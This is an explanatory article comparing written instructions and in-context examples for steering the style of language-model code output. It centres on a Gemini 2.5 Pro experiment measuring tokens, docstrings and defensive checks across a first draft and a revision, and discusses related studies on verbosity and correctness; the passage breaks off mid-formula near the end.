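# Instructions versus examples in the prompt: two ways to control the style of language-model output

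## What does it mean to control style by instruction or by example?

A large language model is a program that generates text. For most requests, there are many acceptable ways to write the answer. A user who prefers one of them can express that preference in the prompt, the text the model receives before it writes, without retraining the model. The two common ways to do this are to describe the style in words and to show samples of it.

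Take a Python function that computes the average of a list of prices.

```python
def average_price(prices):
    """Return the mean of a list of prices, or None if it is empty."""
    if prices is None:
        raise TypeError("prices must be a list")
    if len(prices) == 0:
        return None
    total = sum(prices)
    count = len(prices)
    return total / count
```

The line in triple quotation marks is a docstring, a description for human readers. The two `if` statements are defensive code, which guards against bad input or failure. A developer might prefer this:

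```python
def average_price(prices):
    return sum(prices) / len(prices)
```

One prompt that aims at the change states a rule:

```
Use as little code as the job allows. Leave out docstrings
and input checks unless I ask for them.
```

Another shows two functions and states no rule:

```
Code I like:

def full_name(user):
    return user.first + " " + user.last

def total_weight(parcels):
    return sum(p.weight for p in parcels)
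```

Bohr (2025), in *Show and Tell*, compared prompts of this kind on one programming task with one model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The written rules ended with "Write the minimum code that works". The samples were two short functions, the first of which only loaded a data file.

The two prompts above overlap but are not equivalent. The rule excludes docstrings and checks but does not specify how to name things. The samples also omit docstrings and checks, but they have lower-case names joined by underscores, no type annotations and a single statement in each body as well, and the prompt does not indicate which of these features the developer cares about.

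### The terms

An instruction, sometimes called a directive, is a statement in the prompt of how the output should look. An example, also called an exemplar, demonstration or shot, is a sample output, or an input together with its output, that the user places in the prompt for the model to imitate. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that presented OpenAI's GPT-3, used "zero-shot" for a prompt with only an instruction, "one-shot" for a prompt with one example, and "few-shot" for a prompt with as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100. Few-shot prompts now often contain only two or three examples.

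Instructions and examples overlap. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of prompting techniques, describes a prompt that pairs "Night" with "Noche" and then breaks off after "Morning". The prompt contains no instruction, but the model is clearly meant to translate "Morning" into Spanish. An instruction can also act as an unintended example, as when one typed as a bulleted list gives the model a sample of bulleted writing. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide to the company's Claude models, warns that a prompt's formatting may influence the formatting of the reply, so removing markdown (the symbols that mark headings, bullets and bold type) from the prompt can reduce it in the output.

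In-context learning means that a model picks up a task or pattern from the prompt without any change to its weights, the numbers set during training. Schulhoff and colleagues caution that the word "learn" can be misleading, because the prompt may only specify a skill the model already has.

A system prompt is text placed before a conversation to set the model's behaviour throughout. A turn is one message and the model's reply to it. Companies use different terms for these messages. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, uses "system" only for messages from OpenAI itself and "developer" for those from application developers. Coding agents, which read and edit whole projects, also take standing instructions from an agent context file, a text file in the project with a name such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md.

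How a model responds to instructions and examples in its prompt depends on its training. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) describe the usual two stages in *Position*. In pre-training, the model learns to assign high probability to the next token, a word or piece of a word, given the tokens before it. A model that has had only this stage is called a base model. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and give preferred answers. One part of post-training, instruction tuning, uses pairs of instructions and good responses, and only the response tokens count towards the training signal. Another part, preference tuning, uses a preferred and a rejected response to the same prompt, and the model learns to make the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one.

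A base model treats an instruction as more text to continue. Chan and colleagues point out that a base model given a question and the word "Answer" may continue with a wrong answer and an explanation of why it is wrong, since textbooks contain such passages. Examples suit a base model better because pre-training teaches it to continue patterns. Results from comparing the two methods on base models may therefore not apply to the post-trained models that most people use.

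### Style and functional correctness

Style here means the features of an output that can vary while the output still does its job, such as layout, naming, length, comments and error handling. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses an older and more personal definition, in which code style is a programmer's habit of writing. Functional correctness is whether code does what the user asked, which researchers usually judge by running tests.

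A common score is pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k attempts passes. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pass@k*, set out the calculation. The researcher samples n independent programs, counts the c that pass, and computes

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If 4 of 10 programs pass, pass@1 is 0.4 and pass@5 is about 0.98. The formula takes no account of how the programs look, which is why style needs measures of its own.

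The two properties can only partly be separated. Both versions of `average_price` pass any test that uses an ordinary list of prices, but on an empty list the long version returns `None` while the short one stops with a division-by-zero error. The long version's check for `None` is close to pure style, because Python raises the same type of error anyway when a program tries to sum `None`. A study that never tests an empty list will treat both checks as style, even though the empty-list check changes behaviour.

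Tests also miss other problems. Wang and colleagues checked 1,557 distinct model-written functions that had passed all their unit tests and discarded 286, about 18%, because they did not do the task. Bohr deliberately used a minimal test, running each program once on a five-row file and passing it if it produced a results file or printed statistics. This shows that the differently prompted programs all run, but not that the shorter ones handle bad input equally well. A request about style can also change whether the code is correct, as some of Wang and colleagues' style prompts did.

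### What varies in coding style

The same study gives the most detailed breakdown of coding style in model output. Wang and colleagues took 230 Python tasks from real open-source projects, each with a human solution, and generated ten solutions per task with each of five models, GPT-4 and four smaller base models for code. They kept the solutions that passed the tests, merged duplicates, and removed those that were still wrong, contained superfluous code or did not differ in style from the human solution. That left 1,179 functions, which three annotators compared line by line with the human versions. The annotators started with categories from earlier research, added or redefined a category whenever a difference did not fit, and then annotated everything again.

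They ended with 24 types of difference in five dimensions. The last column of the table gives the average number of differences the annotators recorded per 100 functions.

| Dimension | What varies | A concrete case | Per 100 functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | Spacing, layout of code and comments | Blank lines between blocks, or none | 52.4 |
| Semantic | What names and comments convey | `i` or `index` | 7.5 |
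| Expression and statement | How to write a single operation | `x += 1` or `x = x + 1` | 73.1 |
| Control flow | Loops and branches | A `for` loop or a `while` loop | 18.0 |
| Fault tolerance | Input checks, exception handling | A bare division, or one with a handler for division by zero | 24.3 |

One naming type concerns what a name means, as in the table, and another concerns only its format, as with `authorName` and `author_name`. The high figure for expressions comes mostly from one type, using a different library or project function for the same purpose.

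The annotators disagreed on an average of 37.6% of labels before discussing them, so the boundaries between the 24 types are not sharp. The list did pass one check, in which two annotators rewrote the human solutions to 42 tasks and the comparison with these new versions required no new types. I trust the categories more than the frequencies, which describe models from 2023 and 2024.

 

### How researchers measure style

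Verbosity is the length of an output relative to what the task needs, and length is usually measured in tokens. Barolo (2026) notes in *From Tokens To Agents* that models split the same text into tokens differently, so a count means little unless the tokenizer is named. Bohr counted the tokens in every program with the same tokenizer, cl100k_base, so the counts are comparable within the study.

What a task "needs" is harder to define. Bohr assumes that model code is longer than necessary, but *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) reports that model-written functions have roughly half as many lines as human ones in every language examined. Both can be true, since a program made of short functions may still contain more than the user wanted. In *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance*, Rashidi (2026) trained a classifier to tell the code of nine models from human answers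 on the programming site Stack Overflow, and the size of a code sample was among the strongest cues. For judging a prompt, the more useful baseline is the same model's output on the same task with no guidance about style. The model's in-context steerability is how far its output shifts from that default to match the descriptions or examples in the prompt.

Bohr used three further measures:

- Documentation density is the number of docstrings divided by the number of functions and classes.
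- The defensive ratio is the number of `try` blocks, `None` checks and assertions divided by the number of lines of code.
- Functions per file shows how finely the model has divided the program.

The long `average_price` has a documentation density of 1, and the short one has a density of 0. The long version's defensive ratio is 1/8, excluding the docstring from the line count, because the formula counts the `None` check but not the empty-list check. This ratio also depends on program length, so it can rise even when the number of checks falls. A program with 4 checks in 80 lines scores 0.05, while a 40-line version with 3 checks scores 0.075. Other studies use different measures. *Code Fingerprints* (2026), for instance, uses lines of code, average name length, the share of names with underscores and indentation depth.

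Readability usually calls for human judges. In the study by Wang and colleagues, two annotators judged whether the model's version of each function was better than, worse than or about equal to the human version in readability, conciseness and robustness. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.63 for readability, 0.79 for conciseness and 0.68 for robustness. These qualities can conflict. In one case, the human programmer parsed a version number in a single line, while GPT-4 used an intermediate variable and two comments, which made the code longer but arguably easier to follow. A single readability score also may not show why code is hard to read. According to *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (2026), poorly readable human code most often lacks comments or a consistent style, whereas poorly readable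 model code is most often too complex or has redundant comments.

To compare effects across measures with different units, researchers use the effect size d, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation. Bohr's programs averaged 3.17 functions per file with no style guidance and 4.41 with examples, with standard deviations of 0.68 and 0.97. Pooling the two deviations gives about 0.84, so d is 1.24 / 0.84, or roughly 1.5. A common rule of thumb counts 0.8 as large. But Bohr's standard deviations reflect only the small variation among repeated attempts at one task by one model, which makes d large. The same difference would give a lower d in a study that mixed many tasks. For changes between a first draft and its revision, Bohr divides by the standard deviation of the changes instead, so those values are not comparable with this one.

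### Four meanings of "stable"

A claim that one method gives a more stable style than the other can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of these meanings is not evidence for the others.

Stability across repeated runs means the same prompt gives the same style each time. Models normally choose each token with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, so the output should repeat exactly, but often it does not. Jacopin (2026), in *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code*, had models write the same data structure repeatedly at temperature 0. Claude Sonnet 4 repeated itself perfectly, Mistral Medium gave 50 different programs in 50 runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 30% and 64% on repeatability, depending on the experiment. Ten runs of Opus 4.6 in the language Rust produced six variants, which all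 passed all 28 tests and differed only in stylistic features such as variable names, code structure and comments.

Stability across rewordings means that the style stays the same when the prompt's phrasing or format changes but its meaning doesn't. The opposite is prompt sensitivity. Any test of stability has to allow for variation between identical runs. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), the share of distinct outputs from gpt-4o-mini at temperature 0 was 0.24 when the prompt was unchanged and 0.57 when the researchers perturbed it, so only the difference between the two figures can be attributed to the rewording.

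A style set at the start is stable across turns if it persists through further requests. Some change is legitimate, because a request for better error handling should add code. Bohr accounts for this by giving the model its own first program, asking for the same improvements in every condition, and comparing how much the code grows.

Stability under conflicting evidence means that the style holds even when other parts of the prompt suggest a different one. A user may forbid docstrings and then paste in a sample that has one, or the model's own earlier replies may contain many. In the second case, OpenAI ranks the user's instruction above the model's previous messages, which have no authority. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document containing this ranking, so the ranking describes intended behavior and does not replace testing what the models do.

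## Which shortens code more, and does the effect survive a revision?

In the most direct comparison of the two methods, Bohr's experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a four-sentence instruction cut the length of a program by more than half, while two sample functions cut it by a fifth. In the second half of the experiment, the model revised its own programs, and Bohr concludes that instructions keep code compact when it has to grow and that examples do not. The difference between the first drafts is large and clear, but the conclusion about revision is less secure because it depends on how one measures growth.

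### The task and the prompts

Every run used the same task. The model had to write a command-line tool in Python that scans a folder for CSV files (tables stored as plain text) and checks that each file has four columns: `timestamp`, `user_id`, `event_type` and `value`. The tool then had to compute the total number of events, the number of unique users and the average value for each type of event, and write the results to a file in JSON, a text format for structured data. Only the system prompt differed between conditions:

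- The control condition had an empty system prompt.
- The instruction prompt opened with "I value minimal, functional code". It ruled out defensive coding "unless explicitly required", and docstrings unless a function's purpose was "non-obvious from the name and signature". It closed with the sentence about writing the minimum code that works.
- The examples prompt consisted of the label "Good code example" and two functions. `parse_csv` loaded a file in one line. `calc_stats` returned a dictionary with a total, a count of unique users and an average for each event type.
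- The combined prompt contained both the instruction and the two functions.

Bohr collected 40 programs under each prompt, 160 in all, and then had the model revise every one. The token counts exclude any explanation the model wrote around the code.

The sample functions contain part of the solution. `calc_stats` computes the three statistics the task requires, and both functions use pandas, a Python library that replaces many lines of hand-written table handling with a few calls. Some of the shortening may therefore come from reusing `calc_stats` or from the hint to use pandas, rather than from imitating a terse style. Samples from an unrelated task would have separated these explanations, as would adding docstrings to the same two functions. If the programs were just as short with the docstrings added, the style of the samples could not be the reason.

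The comparison also favours the instruction because the instruction names two of the things Bohr measured, docstrings and defensive code. The model could only infer a preference about them from the samples.

### The first drafts

The table gives the average for each condition, with the standard deviation across the 40 runs in brackets. "Checks" are `try` blocks, `None` checks and assertions, the three things that Bohr's defensive ratio counts.

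| Measure | Control | Examples | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 2,560 (219) | 2,036 (176) | 1,113 (141) | 759 (76) |
| Docstrings per function or class | 0.996 (0.023) | 0.995 (0.022) | 0.379 (0.280) | 0.280 (0.268) |
| Checks per line of code | 0.0491 (0.0068) | 0.0483 (0.0080) | 0.0640 (0.0134) | 0.0728 (0.0092) |
| Functions per file | 3.17 (0.68) | 4.41 (0.97) | 1.99 (0.46) | 2.21 (0.45) |

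Examples shortened the code by 524 tokens (20.5% of the control length), the instruction by 1,447 (56.5%), and the two together by 1,801 (70.4%). The average program written under the instruction was more than six control standard deviations shorter than the control average, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

Neither sample function had a docstring, but with the samples in the prompt, the model still documented practically every function, as it did with no guidance. Because these programs also had more functions, they contained more docstrings than the control programs, about 4.4 each against 3.2, assuming that few of them defined classes. One plausible reason the model kept writing docstrings is that both samples are so simple that most programmers would leave them undocumented anyway. The samples therefore give the model no evidence about whether the user wants docstrings on longer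 functions.

The examples did change the structure of the code. Dividing average tokens by average functions gives about 810 tokens per function in the control condition, 560 under the instruction and 460 with examples. With examples, the model copied the small size of the sample functions and wrote more functions. Under the instruction, it wrote fewer than in the control condition. Bohr interprets this as a pragmatic reading of "minimum code" that favours putting steps inline. A developer who wants short functions might therefore prefer the programs written from examples, although they were almost twice as long overall as those written under the instruction.

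Missing docstrings explain only a small part of the reduction in tokens under the instruction. On the same assumption about classes, programs written with the instruction had about 0.75 docstrings each, about 2.4 fewer than control programs. Even at a generous 100 tokens per docstring, this difference accounts for only 240 of the 1,447 tokens saved. Most of the reduction must have come from the code itself or from comments, which Bohr did not count separately.

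### Why checks per line rose under a rule against defensive code

The instruction discouraged defensive code, but checks per line rose by 30%, and by 48% when the prompt included both the instruction and examples. Bohr attributes this to the model keeping the essential error handling while the rest of the program got shorter.

Bohr does not report the number of checks, but the averages allow an estimate. If a line of code averages 10 tokens in every condition, a control program has 256 lines and about 12.6 checks. The number of checks falls to 9.8 with examples (22% fewer), 7.1 with the instruction (43% fewer) and 5.5 with both (56% fewer). A different number of tokens per line would change the counts but not the percentages, as long as it was the same in all conditions.

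That assumption is probably a little wrong. Docstrings and comments add tokens without necessarily adding lines of code, and the control programs had more docstrings. If docstrings and comments made up 30% of the control programs and 10% of those written under the instruction, the reduction in checks would be 27% instead of 43%. The reduction would disappear only if they made up about 43% of the control programs and none of the others. So the instruction probably did lower the number of checks, though by less than it lowered the length.

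The rule allowed some of the checks that remained, because it made an exception for code that was "explicitly required" and the task explicitly required the tool to validate columns. Bohr's measure also doesn't count ordinary `if` tests, such as one for a missing column or an empty file. If the model removed any of these, the defensive ratio would change only because the code had fewer lines.

### Do the two savings add up?

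Instructions and examples together saved 170 fewer tokens than the sum of their separate savings, although Bohr describes their effects as additive. Strictly additive savings of 1,447 and 524 tokens would total 1,971 and leave programs averaging 589 tokens, but the programs averaged 759.

Adding the two reductions is an odd way to predict their combined effect, since two prompts that each removed 60% of a program would together have to remove 120% of it. Multiplying the proportions left by each method avoids this problem. The instruction left 43.5% of the control length and the examples left 79.5%. If each method removed the same proportion with or without the other, the combination would leave 34.6%, or 885 tokens. The actual average was 126 tokens lower.

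Both gaps are too large to be noise. If the 40 runs in each condition are independent, the result lies about three standard errors from the additive prediction and nearly five from the multiplicative one. The examples removed 524 tokens (20%) when used alone and 354 tokens (32%) when added to the instruction, which had already made the program much shorter.

The combined prompt may also have benefited from the position of its most direct sentence. Bohr describes the prompt as the instruction followed by the examples, but in the printed version "Write the minimum code that works" comes at the very end, after the sample code. The prompt therefore differs from the other two in both its content and the position of that sentence, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Bohr also cautions that the design does not formally estimate interactions, and calls the combination's advantage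 descriptive.

On other measures, the effects of the instruction and the examples do not add up in either sense. Examples alone raised the number of functions per file by 1.24, but adding them to the instruction raised it by only 0.22. Adding them to the instruction also lowered the docstring figure from 0.379 to 0.280, a drop small enough to be chance. *The Impact of Prompt Programming on Function-Level Code Generation* (2024) tested several prompting techniques on GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral and found that combining them did not necessarily improve the code. That study did not aim to minimise length, so it does not contradict Bohr's result for tokens.

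### How much the runs differ

The conditions differ most in consistency on docstrings. The standard deviation was 0.280 under the instruction, 0.022 with examples and 0.023 in the control condition, which had the same average as the examples condition. The low deviation with examples is therefore not evidence that examples make style more predictable. Examples left the model's default of documenting everything unchanged, so the measure stayed at its maximum and had little room to vary.

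The instruction, by contrast, depended on whether a function's purpose was obvious, and the model did not always apply this criterion consistently. The small size of the programs exaggerates the effect, since one docstring more or less in a file with two functions changes the density by 0.5. The instruction is still clearly better for a developer who wants no docstrings, because only some programs will need docstrings removed, compared with nearly all of them when examples are used. An outright ban on docstrings might have given more uniform results, but Bohr tested only the version with an exception.

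The prompts rank differently in how consistent their program lengths were, depending on whether variation is measured in tokens or as a percentage of the average program. The standard deviation was 76 tokens with the combined prompt, 141 with the instruction, 176 with examples and 219 in the control condition. As a percentage of average length, it was 10% with the combined prompt, 12.7% with the instruction and 8.6% in the other two conditions. For someone who has to stay within a token budget, the deviation in tokens matters more, and by that measure the combined prompt was the most predictable of the four.

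### What happened in the revision

After each first draft, Bohr showed the model its own program and asked it to "Review and improve this code for readability, maintainability, and error handling". This request encourages the model to add code, so the useful measure is how much it adds.

| | Control | Examples | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, tokens | 2,560 | 2,036 | 1,113 | 759 |
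| Tokens added | 266 | 268 | 175 | 126 |
| Revised program, tokens | 2,826 | 2,304 | 1,288 | 885 |
| Growth as a share of the first draft | 10.4% | 13.2% | 15.7% | 16.6% |
| Saving against control, first draft | | 20.5% | 56.5% | 70.4% |
| Saving against control, after revision | | 18.5% | 54.4% | 68.7% |

The initial shortening survived the revision in every condition, including the one with examples. Programs written from examples started 524 tokens shorter than the control programs and finished 522 tokens shorter. Bohr's statement that examples bring no "expansion discipline" means only that they did not reduce the number of tokens the revision added.

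With the instruction, the model added 92 fewer tokens to its first draft than in the control condition, and with both the instruction and examples it added 140 fewer. With examples alone, the difference was about one token. As a share of the first draft, however, the order reverses, with the control programs growing least and those written under the combined prompt growing most. These percentages compare averages, since Bohr does not report growth rates for individual programs, but noise does not explain the reversal. The growth rate under the instruction exceeded the control rate by about 5.3 percentage points, roughly three and a half times the standard error implied by Bohr's figures.

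Whether it is fairer to measure growth in tokens or as a percentage depends on what a revision adds. Setting up a log or wrapping the main routine in one error handler takes about the same number of tokens in any program, while adding type annotations or comments throughout takes more in a longer one. If the revision consisted only of the first kind of change, growth in tokens would be the right measure, and we could credit the instruction with limiting it. If it consisted only of the second kind, we would expect programs written under the instruction to grow at the control rate and gain 116 tokens, but they gained 175.

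A request for readability, maintainability and error handling calls for both kinds of change, and the results look like a mixture. From the shortest first drafts to the longest, the model added 126, 175, 268 and 266 tokens. Growth rises with the length of the draft and then levels off, as it might if draft length mattered and the type of prompt did not. Bohr's design cannot rule this out, because the prompts that contained the instruction also produced by far the shortest programs. A cleaner test would be to have the model revise the same finished program with the instruction, with the examples and with neither. Any difference in growth would then have to come from the prompt.

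The choice of measure makes little practical difference over one revision, but it would make more over many. If the growth rates stayed the same, programs written under the instruction would catch up with the control programs after about 18 revisions. If each revision instead kept adding as many tokens to each group as it did the first time, the gap would widen every time. One revision is too few to tell which pattern is closer to the truth.

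The other measures are more mixed than a simple split between instructions that last and examples that fade. Checks per line rose in all four conditions, most in the two with the instruction, reaching 0.0815 with the instruction alone and 0.0921 with both. Again assuming 10 tokens per line, the revision added about 2.0 checks to a control program, 2.3 with examples, 3.4 with the instruction and 2.6 with both. The model added the most checks where its first prompt had discouraged them. This need not be disobedience, because the revision request mentioned error handling and so met the instruction's "explicitly required" condition. But it does mean that the programs stayed compact for some reason other than the model holding back on checks.

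Docstring density also rose in the revision under the instruction, by 0.159 to 0.538, so more than half of the functions and classes then had one. The evidence for this rise is only moderate (p = 0.024, in a study that reports many such tests without adjustment). In the control condition, an average of 0.996 plus a reported rise of 0.020 makes 1.016 docstrings per function or class, but the definition allows at most one. Either Bohr's script counts something besides function and class docstrings, or one of the numbers is wrong. The error is too small to affect the large differences between the first drafts, but it is a reason not to rely on small changes in this measure.

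Examples did seem to limit one kind of growth. The revision added 1.27 functions per file with examples, compared with 1.90 in the control condition (p = 0.020 in Bohr's test). The programs written with examples already had more and smaller functions, so the model may have had less to split up. Even so, the general claim that examples have no influence on later growth is too strong.

### Was the system prompt still there?

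Bohr interprets the slower token growth as a sign that explicit rules still take effect when the user asks for something new, while examples shape only the first draft. This interpretation requires that the rules were still in the model's input on the second turn, because a model called in this way has access to the earlier exchange only through what the new input contains. Bohr states that this input contained the first program and the revision request, but doesn't say whether it also contained the original system prompt. Bohr's published scripts should show whether it did.

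If the system prompt was still present when the model revised the program, the experiment measures how much the instruction or the examples still affect the output after a new request. It gives no evidence about their effect once they are removed. The result for examples would also be more informative, because the model would have added as many tokens as it did with no guidance even though the two terse functions were still in its input.

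If the system prompt was absent during the revision, the explanation based on lasting rules fails. The first prompt could then have affected the revision only through the program the model had written under it. A short program with few docstrings might well lead the model to make modest additions, but it would do so as an example. The instruction would have worked by producing a better example than Bohr's two sample functions.

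Some evidence suggests that a model's earlier output can work in this way. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) describes a conversation in which a user asked the model Qwen3 how to call a Python function defined inside another function and received a tutorial of about 500 words. When the user then asked it to reflect on its response, the model wrote another full tutorial in the same style. This is a single conversation, picked to illustrate the problem, and it concerns the kind of reply more than its length, so it shows that the second explanation of Bohr's result is possible but not that it is likely.

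### Other models, other tasks

Bohr tested one model on one task, with one wording of the instruction and one pair of examples. No one seems to have published a direct replication with all four conditions. Several later experiments are relevant to parts of the result, mostly the effect of instructions.

The size of the effect varies widely. *Say Less, Mean Better* (2026) presents MinimalLM, a system that shortens replies by combining an instruction with a mechanism that stops the model once its answer is complete. For the model Mistral-7B, the instruction alone cut output by 17.5%, compared with 56.5% in Bohr's experiment. The full system's savings also varied across eight subject areas. It saved only 23% in creative writing but 62% in programming, where the average reply fell from 784 tokens to 300. Programming answers may contain more that a model can leave out. If so, Bohr's result would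 be a poor guide to how much a similar instruction shortens prose.

Cheng and Mastropaolo (2026) varied the system prompt, prompting strategy, programming language and temperature for a set of code models. More specific constraints did not steadily improve correctness, and adding examples sometimes reduced it for the larger code-specialised models. Results for Java varied much more with the system prompt than results for Python. These findings concern correctness, not code length, but they are a reason to test Bohr's ranking before applying it to another language or model.

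The closest follow-up on code growth is *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for coding agents. It has 36 programming problems divided into 196 stages. At each stage, the agent received a new specification and had to extend its own code from the previous stage. It could see that code but not the earlier conversation. The researchers compared a plain prompt to solve the problem with a longer one that also listed things to minimise, including abnormal defensive checks, comments that a human would not add, trivial wrappers and large numbers of helper methods. They supplied the prompt again at every stage, so the instruction was present each time the code grew.

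Orlanski and colleagues also measure verbosity differently, as the share of lines that either match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code or duplicate other code in the project. A program can therefore double in length without becoming more verbose in this sense. With the longer prompt, the share was lower by 27.5% for GPT 5.4, 32.8% for GPT 5.3 Codex and 35.6% for GPT 5.5, but in most cases it still rose from stage to stage. GPT 5.4 was the only model whose code improved in quality between the first stage and the last. They conclude that such prompts improve the starting point but have little effect on the later decline.

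That result resembles Bohr's if growth is measured as a percentage. The instruction lowers the initial length or waste, but the code then gets longer or more wasteful at a similar or faster rate. The comparison is limited because the agents were adding new features rather than polishing a finished program, the prompt asked for good documentation and well-grouped functions as well as economy, and no condition used examples. Still, the result shows that keeping the instruction in the prompt throughout does not by itself stop code from accumulating waste.

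The benchmark also tests correctness far more strictly than Bohr did. Bohr used a minimal test on a five-row file, and 317 of the 320 programs across both turns passed it. Orlanski and colleagues used hidden tests that covered error cases and all earlier requirements. Under the prompt against waste, the share of stages that passed every test fell from 14.8% to 9.2% for GPT 5.5 and from 10.7% to 9.2% for GPT 5.4, and stayed at 11.2% for GPT 5.3 Codex. The counts are small (for GPT 5.5, passing stages fell from 29 to 18), so the size of the loss is uncertain.

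Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) found in *When Models Edit Too Much* that an instruction to change little can also make results more correct. They took 400 working Python functions, introduced one or two small bugs into each and had models repair them. Because they had made the bugs themselves, they knew the smallest possible repair, whereas in Bohr's revision nobody can say how much code the request for improvement called for. To measure unnecessary change, they compared the tokens before and after each repair, scored the difference on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1, and subtracted the score of the smallest possible repair.

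The basic request was "Fix and complete my function", with no mention of better error handling. In one case, changing a single line was enough, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, including input validation and handling for missing values. Both versions passed all the tests. Among 530 correct but heavily rewritten repairs from five leading models, 64.2% added broad validation, checks or fallbacks, the most common form of excess. Bohr's instruction was meant to suppress this same habit.

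Zhu and colleagues then added "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to the request. Unnecessary change fell in all 50 settings, which covered different models with and without extended reasoning, and the average fell by about a third, from 0.195 to 0.131. The share of repairs that passed the tests rose by 2.3 percentage points. The models that had rewritten the most improved the most. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort went from 0.299 to 0.159, while Claude Opus 4.7's score barely changed because its repairs were already small. The gain also held when the researchers reworded the instruction.

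This instruction was part of the revision request and concerned the edit rather than the style of the finished program. Bohr's request asked only for improvements, so any pressure towards brevity had to come from an earlier prompt or from the first draft. Adding a similar instruction to Bohr's second turn in all four conditions would show how much of the growth came from the request and how much from the earlier guidance.

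## What do requests for simpler, more readable or more robust output achieve?

Bohr's instruction listed specific things to leave out. People often ask instead for readable, simple or robust code, without saying what that means for the program at hand. Wang and colleagues, who drew up the 24 types of style difference, tested such requests. The requests improved style slightly but sometimes made the code much less correct. The study used an older base model with no training in following instructions, so its results need to be compared with newer ones.

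### Three qualities in one prompt

The experiment used 20 Python tasks that the model, DeepSeekCoder-6.7B, could solve at least some of the time. The model wrote ten programs per task with each of five prompts, or 200 programs per prompt. The plain prompt contained only the first line of the function and a docstring describing the task. The other four also asked for "good coding style practices, including readability, simplicity, and robustness". This request appeared either in a comment before the function or at the end of the docstring, with a short and a detailed version for each position. The detailed version also asked the model to write meaningful inline comments, validate input and handle exceptions, and avoid excessive intermediate variables.

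Two annotators then compared the programs with the human solutions, as in the earlier part of the study.

| Style guidance | Correct programs | Accuracy | Qualities that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 134 of 200 | 67.0% | |
| Before the function, short | 115 | 57.5% | Readability, robustness |
| Before the function, detailed | 137 | 68.5% | Conciseness, robustness |
| In the docstring, short | 75 | 37.5% | Readability, robustness |
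| In the docstring, detailed | 78 | 39.0% | Readability, robustness |

The three principles conflict. In the long `average_price` function, the first would add comments, the second would add checks, and the third would remove the variables `total` and `count`. Those variables help explain the calculation, so removing them makes the function shorter but arguably harder to follow. The ratings fit this trade-off, since the only prompt that improved conciseness was also the only one that did not improve readability. The prompts did not specify which quality should take priority.

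In Wang and colleagues' results, the position of the guidance seems to explain the loss of correctness better than the complexity of the prompt, which they suggest as a possible cause. The detailed version did at least as well as the short one in both positions. Moving the guidance into the docstring lowered the score by 20 points for the short version and 29.5 for the detailed one. This placement may have done so much harm because a base model continues a file in whatever way seems likely, and few docstrings in real projects end with a paragraph of style guidelines. A model trained to follow instructions should be less affected.

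The smaller differences are uncertain. The 9.5-point loss with the short comment is only about two standard errors, even when all 200 programs are treated as independent, although the ten programs for each task are not. Choosing tasks that the model could already solve may also have favoured the plain prompt. For the style ratings, a statistical test showed differences among the five prompts on all three qualities, but it did not compare each prompt with the plain one.

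### The same request to newer models

Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, ran a comparable test on Claude Opus 5.5, gpt-oss-120b and two Gemma 4 models, all trained to follow instructions. One prompt was plain, and the other named general qualities, including maintainability, as goals. Static analysers, which inspect code without running it, then counted suspected maintainability problems in the models' code.

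With the plain prompt, the models averaged between 21 and 29 problems per 1,000 lines. The request for quality raised that rate by 4.0 to 7.1 on all four models. It also made the programs 9% to 14% longer, which would have lowered the rate if the extra lines had been clean, but the programs averaged 0.26 to 0.39 more problems each. The models may have added comments, checks and helper functions that gave the analysers more to flag, but Kadam did not break the additions down by type.

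Other measures changed little. Cognitive complexity, a score that rises with nested code and interruptions in its flow, stayed within the margin of error in nearly every comparison. A model acting as judge rated the code slightly higher in a few cases, by at most 0.14 on a five-point scale, but a second judge from another company did not confirm these increases. The code may still have been easier for people to read. Kadam cites a test in which models' readability scores for Python had almost no correlation with human ratings (0.02).

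The collapse in correctness that Wang and colleagues saw did not recur. Kadam also let each model write four programs per task and picked one using a ranking based on the analysers. Programs written with the request for quality and chosen this way were more correct than a single program written without it in 2 of 15 comparisons and less correct in none. But four attempts without the request, ranked in the same way, had better maintainability results than four attempts with it in 13 of 16 comparisons.

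One result in Kadam's review, from an experiment called CodePromptEval, is more favourable. When a prompt gave the model the role of someone who "follows best coding practices for maintainability", the code was less complex and drew fewer warnings from Pylint, a Python checker, but was slightly less correct. General requests can therefore help on some models and tasks, but there was no sign of a dependable gain on the latest models.

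### What else a narrow request changes

A request about one habit can work well and still change others. In *Token Signatures of Code*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had ten models write Python programs for 22 machine-learning competitions, with 1,000 programs per competition in each run. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used `print` about 22 times per program, far more often than OpenAI's o3. The team added an instruction to keep output minimal and "Avoid verbose prints, debug messages, chatty logs, or explanatory console text". "Output" here means the text a program displays when it runs, so this was not a request for shorter code.

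To compare two sets of programs, the team counted how often each of the 500 most common words appeared in each program. They trained a decision tree, which sorts items by a series of yes-or-no tests, to distinguish the sets, and checked it on programs not used in training. An accuracy of 50% means the tree cannot tell the sets apart.

Accuracy alone cannot show whether the sets differ in one word or in hundreds. The team therefore removed the most informative word, retrained the classifier, and repeated this up to 500 times. If a(s) is the accuracy after s removals, the measure is

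persistence = Σ |a(s) − 0.5|

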